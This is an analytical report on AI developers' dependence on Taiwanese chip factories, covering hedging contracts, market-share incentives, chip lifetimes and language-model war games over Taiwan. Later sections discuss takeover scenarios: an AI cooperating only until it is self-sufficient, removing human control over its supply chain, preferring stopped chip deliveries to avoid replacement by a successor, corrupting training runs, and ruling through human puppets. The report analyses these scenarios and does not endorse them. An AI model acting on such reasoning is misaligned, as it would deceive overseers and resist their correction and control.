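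A working terafab would reduce dependence on Taiwan more than any other deal here. But it would need ASML's machines, as well as know-how that even Samsung has struggled to gain, so a company that has never made a chip is unlikely to make advanced ones in volume before 2029.

| Strategy | Example | If Taiwan's output stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Long purchase commitments | Anthropic and Amazon, over $100 billion | Most deliveries would stop |
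| Several chip families | Anthropic's use of Google, Amazon and Nvidia chips | All three would lose most of their supply |
| Custom chips made by TSMC | OpenAI and Broadcom, October 2025 | Most deliveries would stop |
| American production by TSMC | Nvidia's and AMD's orders in Phoenix | Wafers would continue, but few could become AI processors before the packaging plant opens |
| Another foundry | Tesla and Samsung, July 2025 | Chips would continue if the fab, packaging and memory were all out of danger |
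| A company-owned fab | Musk's terafab | Chips would continue, once the fab worked |
| Renting installed chips | Anthropic and xAI, $1.25 billion a month | The chips would keep running |

Renting installed chips, the last row of the table, gives the quickest protection. Anthropic's contract with xAI, which Augment says came to light in a filing by Musk's SpaceX, costs $15 billion a year. The contract does not depend on future deliveries from Taiwan, but it makes Anthropic dependent on a competitor and does not add to the world's supply of chips.

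Suppliers have begun to invest in their customers too. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each and raised more than $81 billion, according to 唐's *Anthropic今晚掛牌！創史上最大IPO 股人阿勳點出「台股4大受惠股」*. TSMC bought about $500 million of the stock, or 0.03 per cent of the company, according to Ripple's *台積電投資近5億美元 取得Anthropic股權*. Seven technology companies, including TSMC, Nvidia and Microsoft, planned to invest a combined $26 billion, according to 三立新聞網's *【美股盤前】Anthropic招股文件出包！最快今路演 私募陣容驚見台積電*. These stakes may give suppliers a small reason to favour Anthropic in a shortage. TSMC's investment is less than 1 per cent of its planned 2026 spending on factories and equipment, so it is unlikely to affect where TSMC builds.

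### Why a developer may underinsure against a common shock

A war over Taiwan would hurt all competing AI developers at once, so it may not change how they rank against each other. A developer that cares mostly about its rank has less reason to protect itself against such a war than against a loss that only it would suffer.

Suppose two labs have equal budgets and divide the market in proportion to their computing power. One switches to a supply that a war would not interrupt, at a price a tenth higher per chip. That premium is realistic, since AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab cost between 5 and 20 per cent more than those from Taiwan. The insured lab's budget now buys 1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.909 times as many chips as before. A war would halve the computing power of any lab that relied on Taiwan and leave the insured lab's unchanged. The insured lab's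 share of the market would be

in peace: 0.909 ÷ (0.909 + 1) = 47.6 per cent

in war: 0.909 ÷ (0.909 + 0.5) = 64.5 per cent

If neither lab insures, each keeps 50 per cent whether or not war comes. Insurance therefore costs 2.4 percentage points in peace and gains 14.5 in war. If *p* is the chance of war, insurance raises the lab's expected share when

p × 14.5 > (1 − p) × 2.4

which is true when *p* is above 2.4 ÷ (2.4 + 14.5), or about 14 per cent. The threshold is the same if the rival has already insured. An uninsured lab would then have 52.4 per cent in peace and 35.5 per cent in war, so the amounts at stake are unchanged.

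So far it makes little difference that the war would hit every lab. If a disaster halved only the first lab's computing power, its uninsured share would fall to 33.3 per cent, and the threshold for insuring would again be about 14 per cent. The difference appears when a lab fears losing share more than it values gaining it. If it counts each percentage point below 50 twice, the threshold for the private disaster stays at 14 per cent, because insurance prevents a large loss of share, but the threshold for the war rises to 25 per cent, because an uninsured lab would have kept 50 per cent anyway. A cautious lab would see insurance against the war as a gamble, since it gives up some share every year of peace for a gain it may never collect.

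Zhou reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company suspended all customers' access to them until the government lifted the restrictions. The disruption was specific to Anthropic, so customers could switch to other developers in the meantime, but they would have fewer alternatives during a chip shortage.

The 14 per cent threshold changes a good deal with the assumptions:

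| Change in assumptions | War must be more likely than |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Safe chips cost 5 per cent more | 7% |
| Safe chips cost 20 per cent more | 27% |
| War removes a quarter of an uninsured lab's computing power, not half | 33% |
| The government takes away half of the insured lab's wartime gain | 25% |
| The wartime gain lasts three years and the lab decides one year at a time | 5% |

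Prediction-market prices in July 2026 implied a chance of war of about 10 per cent a year. At that rate, a lab would insure if it expected its wartime lead to last three years, but not if it looked only one year ahead. All these figures leave out the harm to everyone else. In a war, each uninsured lab keeps its rank, but customers lose half their AI services. Public money for safer factories, such as the 35 per cent American tax credit, can partly correct for this by reducing the premium.

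For now, though, hardly any lab can fully protect itself against a disruption in Taiwan, even if it wants to. An AI processor made in Phoenix still has to go to Taiwan for packaging, and Samsung is still improving the yield of its 2 nm process. The shortage of chips that don't depend on Taiwan probably explains more of developers' present exposure than the reasoning about market share does. That reasoning will matter more towards 2030, when such chips should be on sale and developers will have to decide whether to pay extra for them.

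### Whether any developer would gain from a disruption

A developer that already owns many chips would lose less from a halt in deliveries than one that is still growing. Suppose an established lab has 100 units of computing power, a newer one has 25, and each expects another 100 next year. If the chips arrive, the established lab will have 200 of the two labs' 325 units, or 62 per cent. If none arrive, it will have half the computing power it planned on, but its share will be 80 per cent (100 of 125 units).

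Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are closest to the established lab's position. xAI has a different advantage because it rents chips to Anthropic. In a shortage, it could charge Anthropic more at the next renewal or keep the chips for its own models, so Anthropic is relying on a competitor for protection against a shortage. Chinese developers that use only domestic chips would also lose little supply, but those that rent foreign processors abroad would face the same shortage as everyone else.

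Anthropic more closely resembles the newer lab. It needs about fifteen times its early-2026 capacity to carry out its plans, and even a mild shortage has hurt it. The Information reported that Claude became less reliable in early 2026 because Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes three options for a developer short of chips: limit how much customers use, turn new customers away, or pay more for computing elsewhere. A war would largely remove the option of buying computing elsewhere.

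Anthropic's investors have paid for future growth. If TSMC's 6.02 million shares in Anthropic are 0.03 per cent of the company, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.7 trillion at the offer price, about 25 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. A halt in chip deliveries would destroy much of that value even if Anthropic overtook every rival.

Anthropic's debts are less dangerous than they look. Mowshowitz explains that most of the $80.7 billion loss reported for the first half of 2026 was an accounting effect of the company's rising share price, and that it had positive cash flow and $131 billion on hand before the share sale. Anthropic probably would not have to pay for chips that never arrived, though it might owe money for finished buildings and power contracts.

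A war would also hurt the established companies. Google and Meta depend on advertising, Amazon sells goods that largely come from Asia, and all of them would suffer in a recession that Bloomberg estimates would cost nearly a tenth of world output. A larger share of the AI market would do little to make up for these losses, so the example gives no good reason to think that any of them would prefer a war.

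Owners of large chip stockpiles have weaker reasons than newcomers to pay for prevention or to share their chips afterwards. Public shareholders may push slightly in the other direction. 台灣大紀元's *美媒：Anthropic上市有利台灣國安* reports an American outlet's argument that Anthropic's listing is good for Taiwan's security. The listing might help, because more Americans now own shares whose value depends on Taiwan's factories. But the effect is probably small, since many already owned shares in Nvidia and Apple.

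### What developers have asked governments for

Developers have argued much more about who may buy chips than about how to protect the factories that make them. At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed selling Nvidia's H200 to China. "It would be a big mistake to ship these chips," he told Bloomberg, in an interview quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Nvidia had lobbied for the sales. Microsoft and Amazon had supported the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill that would have made chip designers serve American buyers before exporting to China.

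Each company's position fits its commercial interest. Nvidia wants more customers, while American developers and cloud companies benefit if scarce chips go to them rather than to Chinese competitors. Amodei says he supports export controls for national security, and that may well be his only reason. But if Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are right, the controls also give China less to lose from an attack on Taiwan. A developer that lobbies for controls gets much of the benefit, while the whole industry bears any added risk of war. Supporters of controls can reply that a China with powerful AI would be the greater danger, and the filing does not establish which risk is larger.

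In October 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, data centres and electrical equipment. The extension would put more of the industry in the United States, but it would also increase demand for processors from Taiwan. The credit would do more to protect supply if it stayed limited to chip factories and packaging plants.

Musk is the most outspoken on Taiwan's political status. In 2022, before he founded xAI, he suggested making the island a special administrative zone under Chinese rule, and Taiwan's government rejected the idea. Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai, so he had a business interest in good relations with Beijing. His terafab would now give him some protection if those relations failed.

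In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Liu (2026) reports in *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* that chip industry sources expected little effect on their sales. Mowshowitz's reading of the filing supports that expectation. On that reading, Anthropic plans to have AI do more and more of its own research, tells investors that it will lose to its rivals otherwise, and will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also warns that strict Western rules could help developers in less regulated countries.

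A slowdown that binds every developer resembles a common shock, because each loses some progress but their ranking stays the same. Anthropic's position is therefore more consistent than it may seem. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, and opposed a general pause. Developers could observe such a wait without cancelling any chip orders, because the processors could serve customers in the meantime.

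AI developers would find it much harder to accept a cap on the world's output of AI chips, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty. A developer with $750 billion of commitments has promised investors, lenders and suppliers that its computing power will keep growing, so it has a strong financial reason to oppose any limit that stops that growth. Developers could weaken that reason by adding a clause to their next contracts that lets them cancel orders without penalty if governments agree to such a cap. Suppliers who think a cap is unlikely should charge little for the clause, and asking for one would be better evidence that a developer is willing to slow down than a public statement would be.

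## Whether an AI system would protect the factories that make its chips

An AI developer that cannot buy new chips loses growth and revenue, but an AI system has more to lose because it exists only while it has chips to run on. A system that cared about its own future might therefore want TSMC's fabs to stay open and, for that reason, want peace in the Taiwan Strait. The strength of this motive would depend on how long the system could manage without new chips and what it wanted them for.

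Similar claims have circulated for years. *Wanted*, a LessWrong post that asked readers for examples, groups them under the heading "They Will Need Us". According to these claims, AI will always need something humans have, and will preserve humanity to get it.

### The argument from replacement chips

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, applied this idea to the chip supply. It was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI could look like everyone on earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replied that an AI that did this soon would probably doom itself as well. Its argument has five steps:

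1. The AI has long-term goals, and can pursue them only while it keeps running.
2. To keep running, it needs electricity, spare parts and eventually new chips. AI Impacts gives GPUs, the kind of processor that Nvidia sells for AI, a life of about five to seven years.
3. People run the power stations and make the parts and chips, and much of what they know exists only in their heads.
4. The AI cannot yet do all this work itself, or cannot be sure that it can.
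5. By killing everyone, the AI would destroy the system that keeps it running, and so defeat its own goals.

AI Impacts considers four objections. An AI might work out how to run the supply chain by itself, but if it killed everyone before trying, its survival would depend on skills it had never used. It might practise first, but people would notice an AI making chips or running a power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. It might enslave or persuade the workers it needed, but they are numerous and live in many countries, so they would be harder to win over than a small chosen group. It might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts accepts this possibility, and points out that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone. However, some people kill others and then themselves, and an AI might do the same.

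The reply about practice is the weakest, because an AI may never need to practise in secret. If factory owners install AI systems to run fabs and power stations because it saves money, those systems will gain the experience openly, with the factory owners' help.

One reader of the post thought it overstated the AI's difficulties. The reader agreed that a power-seeking AI would need people for at least some time, and wanted to know how long. The reader argued that answering this requires imagining being the AI and seriously trying to solve its problems, and that anyone who did so would notice obvious ways around some of them.

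Readers of the LessWrong copy, *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for transformative AI), raised other doubts. One argued that an AI able to kill everyone instantly would already have secured its independence, or would at least see the danger and wait. Another worried that a less capable system might seize data centres and power supplies without planning ahead, and learn only when something broke that nobody was left to help. The second doubt limits the argument, because dependence on people can restrain an AI only if the AI understands that it depends on them.

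AI Impacts was writing about the extermination of humanity, and a war over Taiwan would do much less harm to an AI. Power stations and repair crews in most countries would keep working. The AI would lose most new chips for months or years, which would slow its growth but would not threaten its existence unless its own data centres were attacked. It therefore has a weaker motive to prevent such a war than to keep humanity alive.

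### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR proposed a definition of a self-sufficient AI population, which would no longer have this dependence. It is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

To keep running, a population of AI systems would first have to repair and replace the equipment that powers and houses its chips. It could grow by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same hardware. When those savings eventually ran out, it would have to mine quartz, make wafers, print chips, and build data centres and power stations. Over a longer period, it would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect itself from rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

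AI systems that could do all this but were not yet doing it would not meet Cotra's definition. If the people who build and repair power stations died before AI systems had taken over that work, even very capable AI systems might not build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra expects AI systems to take over the work within a couple of years of becoming able to do it, because AI companies, chipmakers and equipment makers will race to automate their own work.

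In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided the approach to full automation into stages. She distinguished them by what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it left.

| Stage | Effect of removing people |
|---|---|
| Today, in every major sector | Output falls to zero |
| Adequacy | Output falls a long way, but not to zero |
| Parity | Output falls less than it would if the AI systems were removed |
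| Supremacy | Output rises |

Cotra thinks AI systems are close to adequacy in AI research. She expects them to reach it later in AI production, by which she means the whole chain of power plants, chip factories and equipment makers. Before then, AI systems would have to learn physical skills quickly and factories would have to build many more machines for them to operate.

An AI that had reached adequacy in AI production could survive without people, but it would lose most of its output if it killed them. It would therefore have an economic reason to keep human workers until it reached supremacy, which could be years later. However, since it could survive without them, it could risk losing them if it thought they were about to shut it down.

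### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. She defended this forecast in 2026 in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk* with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics for years. Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20 per cent. They disagree mostly about the physical world. Lee would not be surprised if AI systems had the necessary intelligence within a decade.

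Lee doubts that robots' bodies will be ready. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the force needed to pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. Cotra thinks the AI that controls robots limits them more than their bodies do, and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

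The two also disagree about how many robots an AI population would need. Cotra speaks of millions, while Lee speaks of 100 million or a billion. Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. If none of the robots breaks, the total after *n* years is

10,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The total reaches about 10 million after ten years, which is enough for Cotra's forecast. It passes 100 million in the fourteenth year and reaches a billion after about seventeen years.

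Repair could matter more than the rate of production. Lee describes a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has worn out. In the tenth year of the example, factories make about 5 million robots. If each lasted only a week and nobody could repair it, fewer than 100,000 would be working at any time. A human body can work for decades and heals many of its own injuries. Cotra's forecast therefore depends on robots that last, or that other robots can repair cheaply.

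Lee's favourite evidence is Starship, a company that makes small robots that deliver lunches along pavements. Six years ago, he expected the robots to be everywhere soon. They needed no technological breakthrough, and the company has grown a great deal since then, but they are still uncommon. This example is better evidence about markets than about physical limits. A lunch delivery earns little, so the company had only a modest reason to expand. AI companies cannot get as many chips as they want, which gives chipmakers a far stronger reason to pay for automation.

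Lee and Cotra also disagree about how much the unwritten knowledge in chipmaking would hold AI systems back. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings keep a particular machine working. Samsung has long struggled to match TSMC with the same equipment, which supports his view. Cotra replies that AI systems may learn this knowledge on the job before anything goes wrong, because companies would profit from automating the work. Cotra adds that AI systems may also become so good at learning that they can start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

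Her first reply is the stronger of the two while people are still alive and cooperating, since AI systems could then watch experts at work for years. But an AI hoping to become independent would need those experts throughout that time. It would have good reason to keep the fabs busy and their engineers safe, and a war that scattered the engineers would delay its independence.

Cotra and Lee both expect AI to need gradually fewer people. Cotra guesses that sustaining the world's AI systems takes tens of millions of people today. She asks whether a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces, following an AI's instructions, might one day be enough to do the work that robots can't. Lee thinks tens of millions would still be needed, because the last 1 per cent of many jobs has to be done in a particular place, such as a mine in Chile or the top of a telephone pole. The number matters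 because an AI could coerce or recruit a thousand people far more easily than ten million. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it needs, which would give a more useful warning than another forecast.

### How long the installed chips would last

If people disappeared or the fabs closed for good, AI systems would have to live on the stock of chips already installed. The simplest way to estimate how fast that stock would shrink is to assume that a chip is equally likely to fail in every year of its life. With an average life of six years, the middle of AI Impacts' range, the share still working after *t* years is

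e^(−t/6)

after 6 years: e^(−1) ≈ 37 per cent

after 10 years: e^(−10/6) ≈ 19 per cent

So even on this assumption, nearly a fifth of the chips would outlast a ten-year interruption. The true share is probably much higher, because the six-year figure reflects how companies account for chips more than how long chips work. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) explains that a chip's "useful life" is the period over which its owner spreads the cost, and that the owner has to estimate it.

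Estimates based on actual failures differ widely. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, assumes that 30 per cent of GPUs fail each year, because those in the American supercomputer Titan lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. But *SSH-Net* (2026), a statistical study of the same machine, finds that only 4,220 of 19,319 GPUs, about 22 per cent, had either of the two main kinds of failure. The 2.8-year average may cover only the GPUs that failed. Titan ran for nearly seven years, so the counts suggest a failure rate of about 4 per cent a year.

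Newer chips seem to last longer still. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that the operators of Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois, replaced 0.36 per cent of its A100 processors a year and 0.82 per cent of its newer H100s. These rates are based on only six replacements, but other operators also report that their chips last. According to Sean Goedecke, Google has said it runs eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity, and Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server.

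| Basis for the failure rate | Rate a year | Working after 6 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE*'s assumption | 30% | 17% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Six-year average life | 17% | 37% | 19% | 4% |
| Failure counts from Titan | about 4% | 79% | 67% | 45% |
| H100 replacements on Delta | 0.82% | 95% | 92% | 85% |

The last column is the least reliable, because old electronics tend to fail faster than new ones and nobody has run AI processors for twenty years. Still, most of the evidence suggests that AI Impacts worried about the wrong part of the system, because if people were gone, electricity and repairs would stop long before the working chips ran out.

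Nobody seems to have measured how long a power grid would run without staff. *Data-driven Operation of the Resilient Electric Grid* (2020), prompted by the COVID-19 pandemic, points out that research on grid failures concentrates on extreme weather and cyberattacks and assumes that operators, whose skills are hard to replace, will be available. Power stations also need regular fuel deliveries. A large grid would probably fail within days or weeks, though some solar, wind and hydroelectric plants might keep running longer.

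Data centres also need constant attention. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines two and a half years of errors on the Delta supercomputer's 1,168 GPUs. Errors in the links between GPUs occurred about every seven hours, and clearing one takes a reset or a reboot. In one incident, a faulty control processor took a server out of service for 23 hours. In another, a memory error continued for 17 days because no monitoring system alerted anyone to reset the GPU. With staff on hand, the average server was available 99.5 per cent of the time.

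An AI with access to a data centre's software could do many of these resets itself, but it would need a robot or a person to help replace a pump, a fan or a power supply. Because it needs power and repairs, it has an immediate reason to protect ordinary technicians, in addition to its longer-term reason to protect TSMC as a source of chips.

### Byrnes's simpler supply chain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI could survive even if everyone died before it had automated the economy. He imagines an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann that runs on one chip powered by a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots scavenge more chips and panels, and each additional chip and panel can run another copy of the AI. They also build and repair other robots from whatever parts they find. Solar panels can last 30 years, so the AI would not need the grid. It could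 find chips in houses and hundreds of millions more in data centres.

The wear-out formula shows how much time such an AI would have. If it needed only a fraction *f* of the chips it could collect, the stock would last for

average life × ln(1 ÷ f)

An AI that needed a tenth of the chips would have about 14 years before it ran short if the chips lasted six years on average, and about 58 years if they lasted 25, as Titan's failure counts suggest. It could make them last longer by running them cool. The study of Titan's failures found that GPUs near the top of each cabinet failed more often than those near the bottom, and other work on the machine has linked failures to heat.

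Byrnes also argues that the AI could eventually make its own chips with a much simpler supply chain than today's. Human companies compete on cost, so they use EUV machines, which print quickly but are very hard to build. An AI could instead use electron-beam lithography, which draws each pattern with a fine beam of electrons. These machines are much easier to build and can draw finer details, but they are so slow that the AI would need millions of them in enormous warehouses. That would be too expensive for human companies, but an AI with no competitors and plenty of time might accept the expense.

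This is a good reason to think that an AI would not have to rebuild ASML and TSMC as they are today. But lithography is only one part of chipmaking, and the AI would also need pure silicon, chemicals, and machines for etching and measuring. Older, coarser chips would be much easier to make, and might be enough for an AI that could run efficiently.

Byrnes's scenario depends more on his assumptions about the AI than on his assumptions about factories. It needs an AI with human-level ability on one chip and robots good enough to repair one another. Today's most capable models need many processors at once, and robots still struggle with delicate repairs. If such an AI and such robots existed, the AI would have much less reason to keep people alive for the sake of its own survival. It would still lose decades of growth by starting again from scrap. If computing power would otherwise have doubled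 every year, ten years without growth would leave the AI with about a thousandth of what it could have had. An AI that wanted as much computing power as possible would therefore have reason to keep the present supply chain going for as long as it expected to share in the output.

### Keeping the workers without leaving them in charge

Some writers find this dependence reassuring. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation describes a study of how AI might cause human extinction. His team concluded that an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over weapons or other dangerous systems, the ability to win people's help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. It would fail if it lacked any one of them. By that reasoning, an AI that depends on TSMC's engineers would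 fail because it can't keep operating without human support.

But an AI could take power without killing everyone. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that loss of control would come before extinction. Once an AI had firm control, it would be in no hurry and could keep people alive for as long as they were useful. Cotra similarly thinks an AI might take over the world and hold on to it while still relying on people for important physical work.

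*The Silicon Leash*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that an AI that seized control by force would lose the fabs' unwritten knowledge, because nobody can extract it from people who refuse to cooperate. Engineers could do a great deal of damage by working badly, but an AI would not have to use force on them. TSMC's engineers are already paid well to make chips for customers they have never met, and they might keep doing so without knowing or caring that an AI was placing the orders. Coercion also sometimes works, as when imprisoned engineers designed military aircraft for the Soviet Union.

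*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so a superintelligence would not preserve them for their usefulness. This argument is persuasive for an AI that has already reached what Cotra calls supremacy. Before then, some people would be useful to the AI, but it would have no reason to value those who did nothing for its supply chain.

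An AI that depends on chips has reason to protect fabs, power stations, shipping routes and the people who run them. This dependence gives it no reason to accept human control over those things, and some reason to want to remove that control, since anyone who can halt the supply of chips can threaten to do so when bargaining with the AI.

An AI's dependence on people also makes its good behaviour hard to interpret. A reader replying to *One does not simply replace the humans*, another post that argues from dependence, observes that an unfriendly AI would cooperate for as long as cooperation helped it. At each step it would ask whether it was now self-sufficient enough to stop. An AI that helped to calm a crisis over Taiwan might care about peace, or it might only want to keep receiving chips. People could not tell which from its behaviour while it still needed them.

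### When an AI would prefer disruption

An AI's reason to protect the fabs weakens or reverses if its goals are short-term, if new chips would go to a rival or a successor, if it already controls a large stock of chips, or if it is loyal to one state.

An AI whose goal ends soon has little interest in chips that have not been made yet. If deliveries stopped and chips failed at 4 per cent a year, an AI would lose 4 per cent of its computing power in one year and 86 per cent in fifty, so the loss would matter far less to a system that cared only about the next year than to one that cared about the next fifty. The short-term system would not particularly want a war, but it would do nothing to prevent one and might carelessly cause one while pursuing something else. This condition needs the weakest assumption about AI, because a system that only completes its current task, without any long-term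 goals, already meets it.

A successor is the most direct reason for an AI to want the fabs to stop. Developers use new chips to train new models, which then replace the old ones. Suppose an AI has 1 unit of computing power, and normal deliveries would raise that to 8 units in three years. If deliveries continue, there is a chance *q* that its developer replaces it with a model that has different goals. If they stop, it stays at 1 unit and the chance of replacement is only 10 per cent. An AI that values computing power in proportion to the amount it has would prefer deliveries to continue if

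(1 − q) × 8 > 0.9 × 1

which is true whenever *q* is below about 89 per cent. If the AI needs only 1 unit and has no use for the rest, it would want deliveries to continue only if *q* is below 10 per cent. An ambitious AI would therefore accept a large risk of replacement in order to keep growing, while one with modest needs might prefer to freeze the world as it is.

A rival's AI poses a similar threat, since it could use the same chip deliveries to overtake the first. But a war would be a clumsy way for an AI to stop either of them. The governments involved might seize data centres, bomb them or give the chips to a military project with its own model. Corrupting a training run or persuading the developer to delay would be less risky for the AI. All this assumes that the AI knows it is likely to be replaced, objects to that and can plan years ahead, which is a much stronger assumption than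 that it has short-term goals. An AI that was content for its successor to take over would have no reason to prevent it.

Disruption also does less harm to whoever holds a large stock of chips. Like an established developer, an AI that controlled such a stock would gain an advantage over newcomers when deliveries stopped, but no AI controls one at present. Developers decide which model runs on their chips, and they regularly move chips from an old model to a new one. A large stock would therefore change an AI's incentives only if the AI had goals of its own and could stop its developer from reassigning the chips.

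*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a forum post, describes an AI that gains control over hardware by first taking power in one country. It rules through human puppets, builds robots and chip factories there, and secretly hacks systems abroad to slow down other AIs. Such an AI would want fabs in its own country to thrive and might want everyone else's to stop. It would be vulnerable to attack while building, so it would have reason to keep the peace until it finished. The post's guess that this might take about a year looks far too short, since even TSMC needs longer to add one fab at home.

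An AI that was loyal to a state without controlling it would take on that state's reasons for peace or war. An American system would have reason to protect Taiwan's output as long as the United States depended on it. A Chinese system might conclude that halting that output would hurt American AI more than its own side, and could recommend a blockade if it expected the gain to outweigh the damage from a war. Either system could act this way simply by doing what its government asked and doing it well, without any wish to survive.

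That makes loyalty the most likely of these conditions to matter soon. AI Impacts itself doubts that advanced AI will necessarily have long-term goals, and the behavior of today's models in simulated crises is weak evidence either way. But armed forces have obvious reasons to want AI systems that follow orders. If they get such systems, the systems' need for chips will not help prevent a war, because a system whose only goal is to follow orders will protect the fabs or help destroy them as its commanders choose.

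## How AI models behave in simulated crises over Taiwan

An AI system that only follows orders could still affect whether a war starts, because officials may ask it what to do. By 2023, the American military was testing language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for use in planning. Researchers have since had such models play war games, in which players act as governments and respond to a crisis turn by turn. Several of these games concern Taiwan.

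### Games set in the Taiwan Strait

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts, who played a crisis game in 48 teams. In the game, set in 2026, an American carrier group meets a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait, and each team advises the president. On the first move, the team sets rules for opening fire, including rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. On the second, it learns that the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and it recommends a response. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game 80 times for each version of the instructions.

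The game offered 21 actions. GPT-3.5 roughly matched the experts' frequency of use for 16 of them, GPT-4 for ten and GPT-4o for nine. The models were also somewhat more likely to follow de-escalatory first moves with aggressive second moves. Human teams did so 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models. There were so few human teams that the difference between them and GPT-4 could be due to chance.

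The models responded to changes in the instructions in unexpected ways. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's orders to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Asking a model to write out a discussion among the advisers before choosing made its choices more aggressive. But describing every adviser as a strict pacifist or as an "aggressive sociopath" made no detectable difference, and the imaginary advisers rarely disagreed.

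*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a game at George Mason University in December 2023 that left the opposite impression of GPT-4. GPT-4 and a group of people separately played an American security council against a human team playing China. The people threatened force, launched cyberattacks and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade, while GPT-4 mostly proposed talks and defensive measures. The Chinese team backed down against the people, but against GPT-4 it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, Taiwanese-held islands near the Chinese coast, to prepare for an invasion.

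This is very weak evidence that a cautious AI adviser makes an attack more likely, because there was only one game and the Chinese team consisted of Americans who were not fully separated from the human council's discussions. Together, the two studies suggest that GPT-4 had no fixed tendency towards war or peace in a Taiwan crisis.

The newest Taiwan game is in Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*. They gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions as groups of students in American universities. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Mistral 3 and Qwen 3.5-Plus. Each made decisions for the United States, China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The menu for the United States included cuts in exports of chip technology to China, and the players made these choices in the first round:

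| Economic measure | Severity | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction Communist Party members | Low | Students, ChatGPT |
| Press allies to limit trade with China | Low to medium | Claude, Mistral, Qwen |
| Cut chip technology exports by 10 per cent | Medium | Gemini |
| Cut them by 50 per cent | Medium to high | Grok |
| Halt them completely | High | Nobody |

All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, across this game and two others. The published prompt calls for both rounds in one answer, so the models apparently chose their second-round actions without learning how the first round had gone, and the increase may not be escalation. The students heard and discussed the first-round results, which may also explain why the models' agreement with them fell from 25–54 per cent in the first round to 16–33 per cent in the second. The menus had three to six options, so random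 choices would match the students' 17–33 per cent of the time.

Models have also played the governments and chip companies involved in the American export controls of October 2022. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), no player changed its position in any run, even when it announced that it had. Players formed many coalitions across the two blocs only when instructed to include a partner from the other side. With that instruction, 37 of 72 coalitions included members of both blocs, and 23 included both governments. Each setting had only one run, so the results are better evidence of the instructions' effect than of the chances of a chip agreement.

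### Escalation between invented countries

Most other experiments use invented countries, which keeps a model from simply repeating what it has read about real ones. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of one model govern eight countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models and three opening situations, with ten runs of each combination. Each day a country could take up to three actions from a list of 27, besides sending messages. An action in severity class *x*, from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for a nuclear strike, scored

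2ˣ − 4

so the six classes scored −2, 0, 4, 12, 28 and 60. A country that made one peaceful gesture, one show of force and one non-violent escalation on the same day would score −2 + 4 + 12 = 14.

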